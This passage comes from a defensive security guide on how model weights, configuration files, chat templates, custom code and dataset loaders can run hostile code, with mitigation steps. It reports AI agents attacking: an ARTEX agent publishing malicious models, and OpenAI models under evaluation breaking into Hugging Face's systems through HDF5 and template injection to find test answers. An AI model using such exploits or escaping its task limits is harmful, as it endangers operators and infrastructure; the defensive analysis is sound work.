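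The main concern with weights files is the parser. llama.cpp, which many people use to open these files, is written in C and C++ and reads sizes and counts from the file. Suppose a parser stores a tensor's size in a counter that can only hold values from 0 to 255. If a file declares a tensor of 16 by 17 numbers, or 272 in total, the counter overflows to 16. The parser then reserves memory for 16 numbers and copies 272 into it. Real counters are far larger, but a file can declare dimensions large enough to overflow them too. The developers of llama.cpp have fixed several memory errors in the code that reads model files.

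Users can do little about such errors except update promptly and run the program under an account with few permissions. The risk is still lower than with pickle, because an attacker must find a new error after each patch, while pickle's call instruction is a permanent feature of the format.

| Format and loader | What a hostile file can use | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, full loader | Any function Python can import | Only for files whose whole history the team controls |
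| Pickle, `weights_only=True` | A short list of functions; flaws in the restricted machine | When no safer copy exists and conversion has to wait |
| Safetensors | Flaws in a small parser | For weights in general |
| Keras model file | Lambda functions and named functions, if safe mode fails | For trusted sources; otherwise load weights only |
| TorchScript | A stored program and a large set of operators | For the team's own deployments |
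| TensorFlow SavedModel | A stored graph, including file operations | For trusted sources, with little write access |
| GGUF | Flaws in a C or C++ parser | For running language models locally |

### PickleBall

Pickle is still common, even though safetensors is much safer. Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face at ten points over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained pickle models, and 21% offered only pickle models, including 29 of the 100 most popular. Repositories with pickle models had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, and the number was rising.

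About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion downloads came from repositories that also had a safetensors version, which Transformers would normally load, so many of these users never opened the pickle file. The other 400 million or so came from repositories that had only pickle. That is still a large number of downloads, but it isn't a count of people, since automated jobs fetch the same model repeatedly.

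In a sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 219 (15.4%) contained a model that PyTorch's restricted mode refused to load. Library developers sometimes switch the mode off to avoid user complaints. The language library flair switches it off for all its models, including one with over a million downloads. Users who call flair's loading function don't make that choice and may not notice it.

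PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, replaces PyTorch's single list of allowed functions with a separate list for each library. The idea is that a harmless pickle file needs only the functions that rebuild its own objects, and the library's source code shows what those objects are. The tool doesn't need the model's training code, which publishers rarely release.

PickleBall keeps a list of what a file may import, a list of what it may call, and a queue of classes to examine. Suppose a library defines a class `Model` with one attribute, `weights`, of class `Tensor`. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds it to the import list and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes. PickleBall then examines `Tensor`, whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file. It puts that function on both lists and queues the types of its arguments.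 The policy is complete when the queue is empty. In this example, a file may import `Model` and the reading function, but may call only the reading function. The hello file would fail because the library doesn't use `print` to rebuild a model.

PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module at load time and enforces both lists. If a file tries to import something that isn't permitted, the loader substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something uses it. It doesn't raise the error immediately because Python programs can attach extra data, such as notes from training, to an object after creating it, and the source code analysis will not find this data. Most models never use the data again. PickleBall also stops a file from renaming one permitted item as another, which would otherwise let the file call something it is only permitted to import.

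The test set had 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Two research scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to evade scanners. PickleBall stopped all 84 and loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%) with the same results as ordinary pickle. PyTorch's restricted mode also stopped all 84, but loaded only 157 benign models (62.3%). Kellas and colleagues also ran two scanners on the same set; one missed 9 of the malicious models and the other missed 40.

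The overall percentages depend on how many models from each library were in the set, because the results varied by library. PyTorch's mode loaded every model from 12 of the 16 libraries and none from the other four, which were flair, PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 models from those four but failed to load two that PyTorch's mode could. Of its 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models, mostly because the same class has different names in different files. PickleBall therefore makes little difference to users of the 12 libraries but a large one to flair users, since it loaded 17 of the 18 flair models.

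Models took 2.62% longer to load on average with PickleBall than with the version of pickle written in Python. Most programs use a faster version written in C, so the real difference is probably larger, though hardly noticeable next to the time it takes to read a big model. Making a policy took 9 to 30 seconds, once per library version. For 5 of the 16 libraries, Kellas and colleagues first had to edit the source code by hand so that their analysis tool could read it.

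The 100% for malicious files may not hold against attackers who plan for PickleBall, because nobody wrote those files with it in mind. A typical model in the set calls two functions, while its policy permits about 61. An attacker who knows the policy could try to combine permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether this is possible and know of no case. The same question applies to PyTorch's list and to lists that developers write by hand. One of these, in NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*, accepts only the few types that NVIDIA's own saving function can produce. A list that short gives an attacker less to combine, but it suits only one kind of file.

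### Converting old weights

Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes the pickle risk from the converted file. The conversion requires opening the original pickle file once more, so it should run in a process that has no access to sensitive data and no way to send data out.

Hugging Face ran a service that converted models to safetensors on request. In early 2024, HiddenLayer found that a malicious model could take over the service while being converted. The Hacker News reported that an attacker could then propose changes to any repository on the site as the conversion bot, and tamper with other models that people submitted. The service was exposed because it processed strangers' files where they could gain access to a valuable credential.

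For a team's own files, the following procedure avoids both mistakes:

1. Look for a safetensors version from the same publisher. If there is one, use it and skip the rest.
2. Record where the pickle file came from and its cryptographic hash.
3. Start a disposable virtual machine or container for this one file. It gets no network, no credentials and no shared folders, apart from read access to the file and an empty folder for the result. Set limits on memory and time.
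4. Inside it, call `torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint`, which lists the functions and classes that the restricted mode would refuse. Read the list before going on. A NumPy type is normal in an old checkpoint, but a function that starts programs is a reason to stop. The list can miss types that the file builds while loading.
5. Load the file with `weights_only=True` and a current version of PyTorch. If it needs an extra class, permit that class by name. Use the full loader only if nothing else works and the file's source is trustworthy.
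6. Save the tensors and nothing else.
7. Copy out the new file, destroy the machine and open the result in a fresh process. Compare the names and shapes of the tensors with what the model's code expects, and run a few inputs with known answers.
8. Record the new hash, point every program at the new file and remove the old one, including copies in caches and registries.

For a file that holds a plain table of weights, steps 5 and 6 come to a few lines:

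```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

state = torch.load("old.pt", weights_only=True, map_location="cpu")
state = {name: t.clone().contiguous() for name, t in state.items()}
save_file(state, "new.safetensors")
```

The script calls `clone` because PyTorch tensors can share memory, and safetensors does not save tensors that do. Many checkpoints also nest the weights one level down, alongside the training state, and the script then has to extract them.

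If the old file ran hostile code in step 5, that code could have changed the numbers in the new file. The new file would still be safe to open, and the test inputs in step 7 are there to check its numbers. Teams often skip step 8. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers commonly leave the pickle version in place after a conversion, so an older program may keep loading it for years.

### Signs that the safe mode is off

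The most common failure probably looks like helpful error handling:

```python
try:
    state = torch.load(path, weights_only=True)
except Exception:
    state = torch.load(path, weights_only=False)
```

This code keeps old checkpoints working, but it cancels the protection of the restricted mode. That mode stops a hostile file by raising an error, and this code responds to the error by loading the same file without restrictions, which lets it run.

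PyTorch itself seems to have had such a fallback. *Submit #774681* (ez-lbz, March 2026) describes how version 2.10.0 loads `.pt2` files, a newer format for exported models. If safe loading fails, the loader switches to full pickle, and a setting inside the file can also request full pickle directly. The user cannot disable either behavior. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026), which appears to describe the same flaw, the project had not yet responded. Until the flaw is fixed, `.pt2` files from outside sources are best treated like full pickle files.

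Other signs are easy to search for. Code that passes its own `pickle_module` doesn't get the new default. The environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` turns off `weights_only` for every call that doesn't set it explicitly, and someone may have left it in a container image after using it to get past an upgrade. A list of permitted classes that grows with every new model suggests that people are pasting in whatever classes appear in the error message. An old pinned version of PyTorch is also a warning sign. According to Conference Intel, many projects had pinned a particular old release, which left their users exposed to the TorchScript flaw long after it was fixed.

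Bandit's *B614* check flags unsafe `torch.load` calls, and PyTorch's TorchFix flags calls that don't set `weights_only`. Teams usually run these tools on their own code, so they miss cases where an installed library such as flair has turned off the restricted mode. Setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` makes every `torch.load` call use that mode, regardless of how the call is written. Some models will then stop loading, which shows the team which ones relied on full pickle.

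You can also test this directly by saving the `Greeting` object from above with `torch.save` and giving the file to every program that loads weights. Each program should return an error. If "hello" appears on the screen or in a log, the program runs full pickle somewhere, perhaps in a forgotten fallback. The test doesn't cover memory errors or TorchScript.

### What a safe weight format leaves open

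Safetensors protects against code hidden in the weights, but not in the other files that usually come with a model. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file storing the training settings, even though the original publishers use safetensors. A user who loads such a file is again exposed to any code hidden in it. Attacks can also come through a model's configuration, templates and custom code.

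The format doesn't guarantee that the weights are safe either. Poisoned weights load normally, and so does a valid file that an attacker has substituted for the original. Only checking the file against a hash from a trustworthy source would reveal the substitution. A very large file can still fill the machine's memory, and the surrounding program needs to check any values it uses as positions in memory, wherever they come from.

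## Model repositories: configuration files, templates and custom code

A safe weights file usually comes in a repository with a configuration file, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model reads), a chat template and sometimes Python code. In Hugging Face's libraries, the setting `trust_remote_code` is meant to let the user decide whether that Python may run. In 2026 researchers found several ways to run code with the setting off, and some tools switched it on for all users.

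### What `from_pretrained` fetches, and in what order

Suppose a repository contains this `config.json`:

```json
{
  "model_type": "demo",
  "auto_map": {
    "AutoConfig": "configuration_demo.DemoConfig",
    "AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_demo.DemoModel"
  }
}
```

In each `auto_map` entry, the part before the dot is a Python file in the repository and the part after it is a class in that file. Many respectable models have such files. Siddiq and colleagues show one from DeepSeek-R1, `configuration_deepseek.py`, which defines the model's settings. Loading the demo model and then chatting with it takes six steps:

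| Step | What the loader does | What a hostile file can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads `config.json` | Set values that later steps act on |
| 2 | Imports `configuration_demo.py` | Run any statement in the file |
| 3 | Imports `modeling_demo.py` and builds the model | Run any statement in the file |
| 4 | Reads the weights | Call functions, if the file is pickle |
| 5 | Loads the tokenizer, in a separate call | Run statements, if the tokenizer has its own Python file |
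| 6 | Fills in the chat template at the first message | Evaluate expressions |

`trust_remote_code` should control steps 2 and 3 and any Python file in step 5. It does not affect pickle weights or chat templates. The setting has been off by default in Transformers since version 4.30, according to GitHub's *GHSA-9XQ9-36W5-Q796* (2026), an advisory about another tool.

Step 2 catches people out because it happens so early. If `configuration_demo.py` begins with `print("hello")`, this code prints the word without downloading any weights:

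```python
from transformers import AutoConfig
AutoConfig.from_pretrained("your-org/demo", trust_remote_code=True)
```

A script that only looks up the number of layers in a hundred models can therefore run code from a hundred publishers.

### CVE-2026-4372: one field in the configuration

In *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, Pluto Security describes a flaw it found in how the Transformers library turned `config.json` into a Python object. The library handled a few known entries, then copied every remaining entry onto the object in a loop, whatever the entry's name. An attacker could therefore set attributes that the developers had reserved for the library's own use.

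One of these attributes selects the implementation of attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate the parts of a text to each other. Some implementations run faster on particular hardware. In March 2025 Hugging Face added a way to publish implementations on its hub as Python packages, which it calls kernels. If the attribute's value looked like a repository name, Transformers downloaded the package from that repository and imported it without checking `trust_remote_code`.

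An attacker needed two repositories, one with a plausible model and one with a Python package. One extra field in the model's configuration pointed to the package. Loading the model in the ordinary way ran the package's code before `from_pretrained` returned, and the model could still work normally.

The developers had anticipated part of the danger. Transformers removed the private field when it saved a configuration. It also replaced the corresponding public field with the caller's choice when it read one. But nothing removed the private field from a configuration that a stranger had written.

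According to Pluto Security, the vulnerability affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also have the optional `kernels` package. Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, contains the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected, which is probably too broad, since Pluto Security found that the vulnerable path first appeared in 4.56.0. That record dates from 24 May, 81 days after the fix, so a team that relied on vulnerability databases had no warning until then. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly installations.

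Pluto Security's figure of about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions, which press reports repeated, greatly overstates the exposure. The attack also needs the `kernels` package, which people downloaded only about 1.7 million times in the same period, less than 1% as often. Neither figure is a count of machines, since one download may end up in a container image on a thousand servers. Pluto Security plausibly argues that the machines with `kernels` matter most because they tend to be GPU servers with valuable credentials, which is a reason to quote the smaller number.

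Upgrading fixes the vulnerability. OSV's record also names the field, so a team can search its cached configuration files for attempts to exploit it.

### The Diffusers flaws and where a check belongs

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It downloaded a model in two requests, first the configuration and then the rest of the repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the trust check ran against the result of the first request, while the code came from the second. The security firm Zafran, which published its findings on 27 July 2026, found several ways to make the two disagree:

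- **CVE-2026-44827** (severity 8.8 out of 10). If the user asked for no custom pipeline (Python code that runs the whole generation process), the loader still turned the missing value into a file name and looked for that file in the repository. The check followed a different path and didn't notice the file, so the loader ran it.
- **CVE-2026-45804** (7.5). An attacker could change the configuration between the two requests. The check saw a harmless version and the loader a hostile one.
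- **CVE-2026-44513** (8.8). This number covers three more variants. One skipped the check completely when the user loaded the model from a folder on disk.

In Zafran's tests, the gap between the two requests lasted about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only if the victim had no cached copy of the model. The gap is short, but a popular repository has many downloads that could fall within it. Suppose a model gets a million first-time downloads a month, spread evenly, or about 0.39 per second. Each time the attacker swaps the configuration, an average of 0.39 × 0.3 ≈ 0.12 users are in the gap, so the attacker would need eight or nine swaps on average to catch one. An attacker who controls the repository can make that many, although each swap leaves a trace in the repository's history.

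The Hacker News traces all the variants to a gap between the time of check and the time of use, but only CVE-2026-45804 requires the repository to change. In CVE-2026-44827 the files stay the same, but the check and the loader treat different files as code. Requesting one exact version of the repository closes the timing gap but does not fix this mismatch.

The variant for local folders affects teams that load a model from a copy they downloaded earlier. According to The Hacker News, the maintainers advise teams that cannot upgrade yet to search these copies for unexpected Python files, especially in the subfolders for the model's components.

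Hugging Face fixed the variants in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the check to the step that loads the Python module. The same rule would suit any loader: the function that imports a downloaded file should ask for permission itself, immediately before the import. In outline:

```python
def import_downloaded(path, allowed=False):
    if not allowed:
        raise PermissionError(f"{path} is custom code")
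    return run_module(path)
```

A check that runs before the import has to predict what the loader will do, and any new feature can make that prediction wrong, as kernels did in Transformers. If the check is in the import function, a feature whose author forgot about permissions stops with an error. The value of `allowed` has to come from the user, never from a file in the repository. Any other package with its own import function, such as `kernels`, needs its own check.

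Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged. The setting may therefore still fail in some cases, even in version 5.3.0.

### How common custom code is

In a January 2026 study of five platforms, Siddiq and colleagues counted a repository as containing custom code if it had the tag `custom_code` or a Python file with one of the usual names, such as `tokenizer.py` or a name beginning with `modeling_`. For OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, they counted every repository.

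| Platform | Share with custom code | Number of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 of 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 of 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 of 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 of 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 of 2,107,935 |

The method finds repositories that contain such files, including some that would load without them. The share of repositories with custom code also differs from the share of loads that involve it. On Hugging Face, 64.4% of the models with custom code generate text, so a user who tries every new language model will encounter custom code far more often than one time in sixty.

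The repositories held 128,487 Python files. Siddiq and colleagues traced calls from the files that a loader opens first and found that 67,009 of them could run during loading. They ran four analysis tools on those files. On Hugging Face, each tool flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories with custom code.

These percentages overstate the danger. Bandit had the highest share, but 78% of its findings were `assert` statements, which stop a program when an assumption is false and are normal in research code. YARA, which looks for the signatures of known malware, flagged 2,562 repositories, but 83% of its matches were for a file format used in 3D drawings. Siddiq and colleagues see no clear evidence of malware in the YARA results.

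Semgrep reported 1,737 cases of unsafe deserialisation on Hugging Face and 517 places where the code might run text as code. Bandit found 3,803 downloads from the hub that didn't specify a fixed version. These findings deserve more attention than the others because someone who has read a model's Python files and judged them harmless may still run harmful code from a pickle file that those files open, or from a script that they download next month.

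The four tools look for weaknesses and known signatures, so they may miss a cleanly written program that steals keys. Siddiq and colleagues also tried the scanners ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, which found nothing in the code that could run during loading. They explain that these scanners mainly inspect serialised model files and do little to check the Python files alongside them.

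#### What developers misunderstand

Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions, mostly GitHub issues and pull requests, to learn how developers understand `trust_remote_code`. Many developers believed that setting it to `True` only lets the library read metadata. Others confused it with choosing a model version and thought that pinning a version also granted trust. Some assumed that the setting works the same way in every library, although pipelines and serving tools do not always pass it on.

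The discussions came from a search for the setting's name, so they show that these mistakes occur but not how many users make them. The first mistake is easy to understand because `AutoConfig` sounds like a function that reads metadata, but `trust_remote_code=True` makes it run Python.

The platforms do little to correct this. As of October 2025, Hugging Face showed warnings about custom code, but not in the sample code that people copy from model pages. PyTorch Hub asked users to confirm. None of the five platforms isolated custom code while a model was loading.

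### The ARTEX campaign

In November 2026 an AI agent used custom code to attack people who load models. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes ARTEX as an open-source system for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) that works with any language model its operator connects. Criminals soon adopted it. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX. According to Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, the FBI described intrusions that gained privileged access in under three hours.

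JFrog found the Hugging Face campaign on 24 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a summary of JFrog's report, a new account published what looked like a tuned version of Llama 3.2. The repository's `auto_map` pointed to hostile Python files, two pickle files held the same code, and the chat template was written to break out of the template engine. The code collected data including environment variables and the access token of the surrounding Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers).

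Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on the machine that had built it, and the test sent the agent's own secrets to a public repository. These included an OpenAI key, a database password and a task list. From them, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an ARTEX agent running on GPT-5.4 was responsible, but it could not identify the person directing the agent.

Five hours later the same account published a second model, which contained only the custom code and no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning, probably because there were no pickle files, given what Siddiq and colleagues found about scanners. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

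The hostile code sent the stolen data out through Hugging Face itself, using a write token it carried to save the data as a new file in the attacker's repository. A firewall that lets a server contact only Hugging Face would have let this through. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing such servers to download from Hugging Face but blocking requests that write to it.

The campaign did slight damage, but it shows how little effort these attacks now take. Within hours, the agent had tried three routes, tested a tokenizer loader with nine malformed repositories and published a version that drew no warning.

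### Chat templates are small programs

A chat template goes through a list of messages and treats the user's differently from the model's, so it contains loops and conditions as well as the expressions that make template injection possible. Most templates use Jinja, a general-purpose template engine for Python. The template may come with the tokenizer's files or, in a GGUF model, in the same file as the weights.

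Jinja evaluates expressions on Python objects. Every Python object has attributes that lead to its class, and from there an expression may be able to reach other classes and then a function that starts programs. A template containing such an expression can do more than format text. It can run programs of the template writer's choice on the server.

Jinja also has a sandboxed mode that blocks access to these internal attributes. The two modes differ by a line of code:

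```python
from jinja2 import Environment                            # no restrictions
from jinja2.sandbox import ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment  # blocks internals
```

Transformers uses Jinja's sandbox. ThreatRoundup notes that the sandbox blocks the template in the first ARTEX model, while a server that renders templates with plain Jinja would have run the code. So whether a model is dangerous can depend on the program that loads it. A team can check which mode its serving tool uses by searching the source code for `Environment(`. The sandbox is a filter, like PyTorch's restricted mode, and may have flaws of its own.

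The template runs only when someone starts a conversation, so loading the model will not reveal a hostile template. Neither `trust_remote_code=False` nor safetensors weights will stop it from running. Programs that use a model only to classify text may never render the template, so its row in the inventory depends on the program as well as the file.

A team that needs only a few models can replace each publisher's template with a copy it has read, since templates are usually short enough to read. Reading them also helps catch harmful templates that break no rules, such as the Malspark models' templates, which put the attacker's instructions into the conversation.

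Dataset configurations can also contain templates, and intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 through its dataset processing.

#### Metadata that names a function

Some loaders build objects from names in a model's metadata, as Keras does with its layers. The pattern is convenient, since one short function can create any component:

```python
from importlib import import_module

def build(entry):
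    module = import_module(entry["module"])
    return getattr(module, entry["name"])(*entry["args"])

build({"module": "builtins", "name": "print", "args": ["hello"]})
```

The entry is plain data and could come from a JSON file, yet the last line prints "hello". An attacker who writes the entry can choose any other function installed on the machine. No Python file comes with the model, so searching the repository for custom code finds nothing.

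A safer loader keeps a fixed table that maps each allowed name, such as "linear" or "dropout", to a particular class, and rejects any other name. Checking only that a name begins with a trusted package's name is weaker, because large packages contain functions that read files or start programs, and may import others that do.

### Who is responsible when a tool decides

Some tools run a model's custom code without asking the user. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6859* describes a training script in InstructLab, a tool for adapting language models, that always passes `trust_remote_code=True`. Anyone who uses the script with a hostile model runs that model's code. GitHub's advisory describes the same practice in versions up to 0.12.3 of LMDeploy, a tool for compressing and serving language models. Every load calls the function that identifies the model's architecture, and that function sets `trust_remote_code`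 to true.

One can object that this is not a vulnerability, because the user chose the repository. The LMDeploy problem's reporter, ibondarenko1, accepts much of this objection, stating in a revised report that nobody attacks over the network and that the user "explicitly types the repo name". ibondarenko1 now describes the problem as a matter of safe defaults and has lowered its severity from full remote code execution to 5.5 (medium).

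GitHub still lists the LMDeploy flaw as high severity, and the severity formula supports that rating. The formula already has an input for attacks that need the user's help, and the LMDeploy report fills it in. The report's inputs are identical to those for CVE-2026-4372, which OSV scores at 7.8. InstructLab made the same mistake, but its flaw scores 8.8, mainly because Red Hat classes the attack as coming over the network instead of locally.

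The objection also treats two decisions as one. A user who types a model's name is choosing which model to try. Letting the model's publisher run programs on the machine is a separate decision, which Transformers and the serving tools vLLM and TGI leave to the user. LMDeploy gave its users no way to refuse. A company could forbid `trust_remote_code=True` in its own code, enforce the rule and still run custom code every day through a tool like LMDeploy. The objection would be right if LMDeploy had offered the choice and the user had said yes.

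ibondarenko1 suspects that LMDeploy's developers set the value because some of their organisation's own models need custom code. A command-line option, off by default, would serve those models just as well. In the meantime the burden falls on users: Red Hat advises them to load only models from trusted sources, review each model's origin and consider running InstructLab in isolation.

For a threat model, the argument about blame matters less than finding such tools. This command searches the installed packages in a project's Python environment:

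```
grep -rn "trust_remote_code.*True" --include="*.py" .venv/lib/
```

It also finds functions that have `True` as their default value, along with harmless comments and tests, so a person has to read the results. Any serving or training tool in the list is worth checking before anyone gives it a stranger's model.

### Refuse, copy or isolate

Most teams should refuse custom code by default. Siddiq and colleagues found that more than 98% of Hugging Face's repositories contain none. If a new model needs custom code, a team may be able to wait for a native version, because library maintainers often add popular architectures to the library itself. Waiting also gives others time to notice a hostile upload. Writing `trust_remote_code=False` explicitly in each call makes the decision visible to reviewers, but the libraries must be up to date for the setting to reliably block custom code.

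Some models are worth the trouble of a review. The files that could run during loading in the hosting study average about 1.5 per repository, so there is often less to read than people fear. A reviewer can proceed as follows:

1. Download the repository at one exact commit, without loading it.
2. Read every Python file that `auto_map` names and every file that those import. An entry can point to a different repository, which then needs the same treatment.
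3. Look for code that starts programs, opens network connections, reads environment variables, evaluates text or loads pickle files. A model's architecture rarely needs any of these.
4. Copy the approved files into the team's own code and remove `auto_map` from the local configuration.
5. Import the class from there and load the weights into it, with `trust_remote_code` off.

With the demo model, the last step looks like this:

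```python
from our_models.modeling_demo import DemoModel
model = DemoModel.from_pretrained("models/demo")
```

The publisher can now change the repository without changing what the team runs. The team no longer gets corrections automatically, though, and somebody has to read the differences before adopting a new version. Leaving the code on the hub and passing the commit's hash as `revision` takes less work. But if the code is in a different repository from the model, `revision` pins only the model, and the call also needs `code_revision`.

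The benchmark job from the inventory loads hundreds of unknown models a night, too many for a person to review, and refusing custom code would exclude many of the models it exists to test. It therefore has to run them in an isolated process that has no token for the hub and cannot write to the production bucket. A separate process can then publish the scores, provided it reads them as plain numbers and opens nothing else that the first process produced.

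## Datasets and the programs that read them

A dataset on a hub is a repository, and its rows are only one part of it. A repository of film reviews might also hold a compressed archive, a configuration that sorts the files into training and test data, an index of positions in a larger file, and a Python script that turns these files into rows. A program that shows only the first ten reviews may still have to unpack the archive, read the configuration, look up positions in the index and run the script.

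### What comes with the rows

A dataset's loading script is custom code that lists the files to download and then produces the rows one at a time. This is useful because researchers store their data in many different layouts. Like a model's Python files, the script runs as soon as the loader imports it.

A configuration can be as harmless as this block, which Hugging Face reads from the top of a dataset's README file:

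```yaml
configs:
- config_name: default
  data_files:
  - split: train
    path: "data/train-*.parquet"
```

Here the loader only has to find files with matching names in the repository. The risk grows if a loader also accepts paths outside the repository or evaluates an expression to locate the data.

Compressed archives bring two older problems. The usual compression method in ZIP files can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10 MB upload can unpack to 10 GB and fill a disk. An archive entry named `../settings.txt` may also land outside the intended folder. If such an entry overwrites a Python file that the program later imports, the program runs the attacker's code. Python's `tarfile` module rejects names like this when the caller passes `filter="data"`, which became the default in Python 3.14.

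A row may also contain data in another format, such as an image, an array or an archive, which a second loader then opens. Arrays from NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical work, can contain pickled objects. Since 2019, NumPy has not loaded these by default, but it still does if the caller sets `allow_pickle=True`. A similar weakness was found in 2023 in PyArrow, a common reader for Parquet, a table format that many large datasets use. PyArrow unpickled the descriptions of certain custom column types, so a Parquet file could run code when it was read. Version 14.0.1 fixed this.

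### How loading scripts disappeared

In early versions of Hugging Face's `datasets` library, a call such as `load_dataset("your-org/reviews")` ran the publisher's Python loading script without the user's consent. Version 2.16 (December 2023) introduced `trust_remote_code` for datasets, but if the user left it unset, the library only showed a warning and still ran the script. Version 2.20 (June 2024) required consent, and version 4.0 (July 2025) removed support for loading scripts.

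Hugging Face could do this more easily for datasets than for models. A new model architecture needs its code every time someone uses it, whereas a dataset's author can run the script once and publish the resulting rows as Parquet. The change caused problems for people who used older datasets that nobody had converted. Some of them will have pinned an old version of the library to keep their programs working, so it is worth checking a project's requirements for a line such as `datasets<4.0.0`. If the installed version is older than 2.20, scripts may run without asking the user first.

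### A dataset that read the worker's secrets

Hugging Face shows the first rows of many datasets on its website. To do this, machines called workers open the files that people upload, so anyone with an account could make a production worker open a file of their choice. In July 2026, a set of OpenAI models under evaluation used this to get into the company's internal systems while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

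The first technique used HDF5, a format for large scientific arrays. HDF5 has a feature called external raw storage, which lets a file describe an array but keep its values in another file. This script creates such a file and reads it:

```python
import h5py

with open("notes.txt", "w") as f:
    f.write("hello")

with h5py.File("demo.h5", "w") as f:
    f.create_dataset("text", shape=(5,), dtype="uint8",
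                     external=[("notes.txt", 0, 5)])

with h5py.File("demo.h5", "r") as f:
    print(bytes(f["text"][:]))   # b'hello'
```

`demo.h5` holds only the name `notes.txt`, a starting position and a length, not the word "hello" itself. The library looks for `notes.txt` on whichever machine opens `demo.h5`.

On 11 July an agent uploaded an HDF5 file that referred to a special file under `/proc`, where Linux makes a process's environment variables readable. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a request for the dataset's first rows three minutes later returned the worker's environment variables, including production credentials. The agents read the worker's source code the same way, which probably helped them find the next weakness.

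Hugging Face had a list of permitted addresses for its loader. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, says the list covered remote addresses but ignored local paths. noze places the local paths in the dataset's configuration, while OpenAI places them in the HDF5 file, which is where HDF5's external storage feature records them. A defender should check both, since searching only the configuration would miss a path inside a binary file.

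### From a template to several clusters

The second technique abused fsspec, a Python library for reading files from many kinds of storage. It accepts an index that gives the location, starting position and length of each piece of data. If every piece is 1,000 bytes long, one template can replace thousands of entries by giving the starting position of piece *i* as `{{ i * 1000 }}`. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* (Hatagale, 2026) reports that the agent put its own expression in a field meant for a starting position. The loader evaluated it with Jinja outside the sandbox, so this template injection could run programs on the worker.

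OpenAI's report and noze's summary give these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A worker returns its environment variables as dataset rows |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The template runs its first command on a worker |
| 11 July, 19:53 | An agent gains full control of the machine under a worker |
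| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential opens several internal clusters |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut network access |

For eleven and a half hours the agents could read files but had not run a command. But the credentials they had read were already useful, and agents in other test runs shared and reused them.

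Once the agents could run commands, they installed a small script on the workers. Every five seconds, the script fetched new commands from a public dataset, and it uploaded the results to the same dataset. OpenAI counts 41 workers on which its agents ran code. Traffic between these workers and Hugging Face's own datasets would have looked fairly normal, since the workers' job was to handle datasets.

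The workers could also reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a machine temporary credentials for its own role. With these credentials and Kubernetes tokens, the agents took over the underlying machine and read secrets stored in the cluster. One secret belonged to a connector that several clusters shared. According to noze, Hugging Face had mistakenly put the connector's account in an administrators' group, so one stolen credential gave administrator rights on several clusters. OpenAI's report makes a more limited claim, listing administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged container in another.

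Callahan (2026) puts most of the blame on the two flaws in the data-loading pipeline, while noze puts it on the accounts and credentials behind the pipeline. The agents got in through the loading flaws, but those flaws don't explain how a program for previewing datasets led to control of several clusters. If the worker had held no valuable credentials and had no way to obtain any, the agents would have gained little more than the worker itself. An inventory that ranked systems by what they could reach would have placed this worker near the top.

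### The change in Hugging Face's account

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported two code-execution paths, a "remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection. Given this wording, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reasonably inferred that the dataset had most likely specified a version of the `datasets` library below 4.0.0, which could still run loading scripts.

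Hugging Face's detailed timeline of 27 July differs from the first disclosure. In the passages Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the HDF5 step returns the contents of local files, and only the template injection runs code. A threat model based on the first disclosure needs correcting, because a scanner that looks for code would find nothing suspicious in a file like `demo.h5`.

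### What the agents touched

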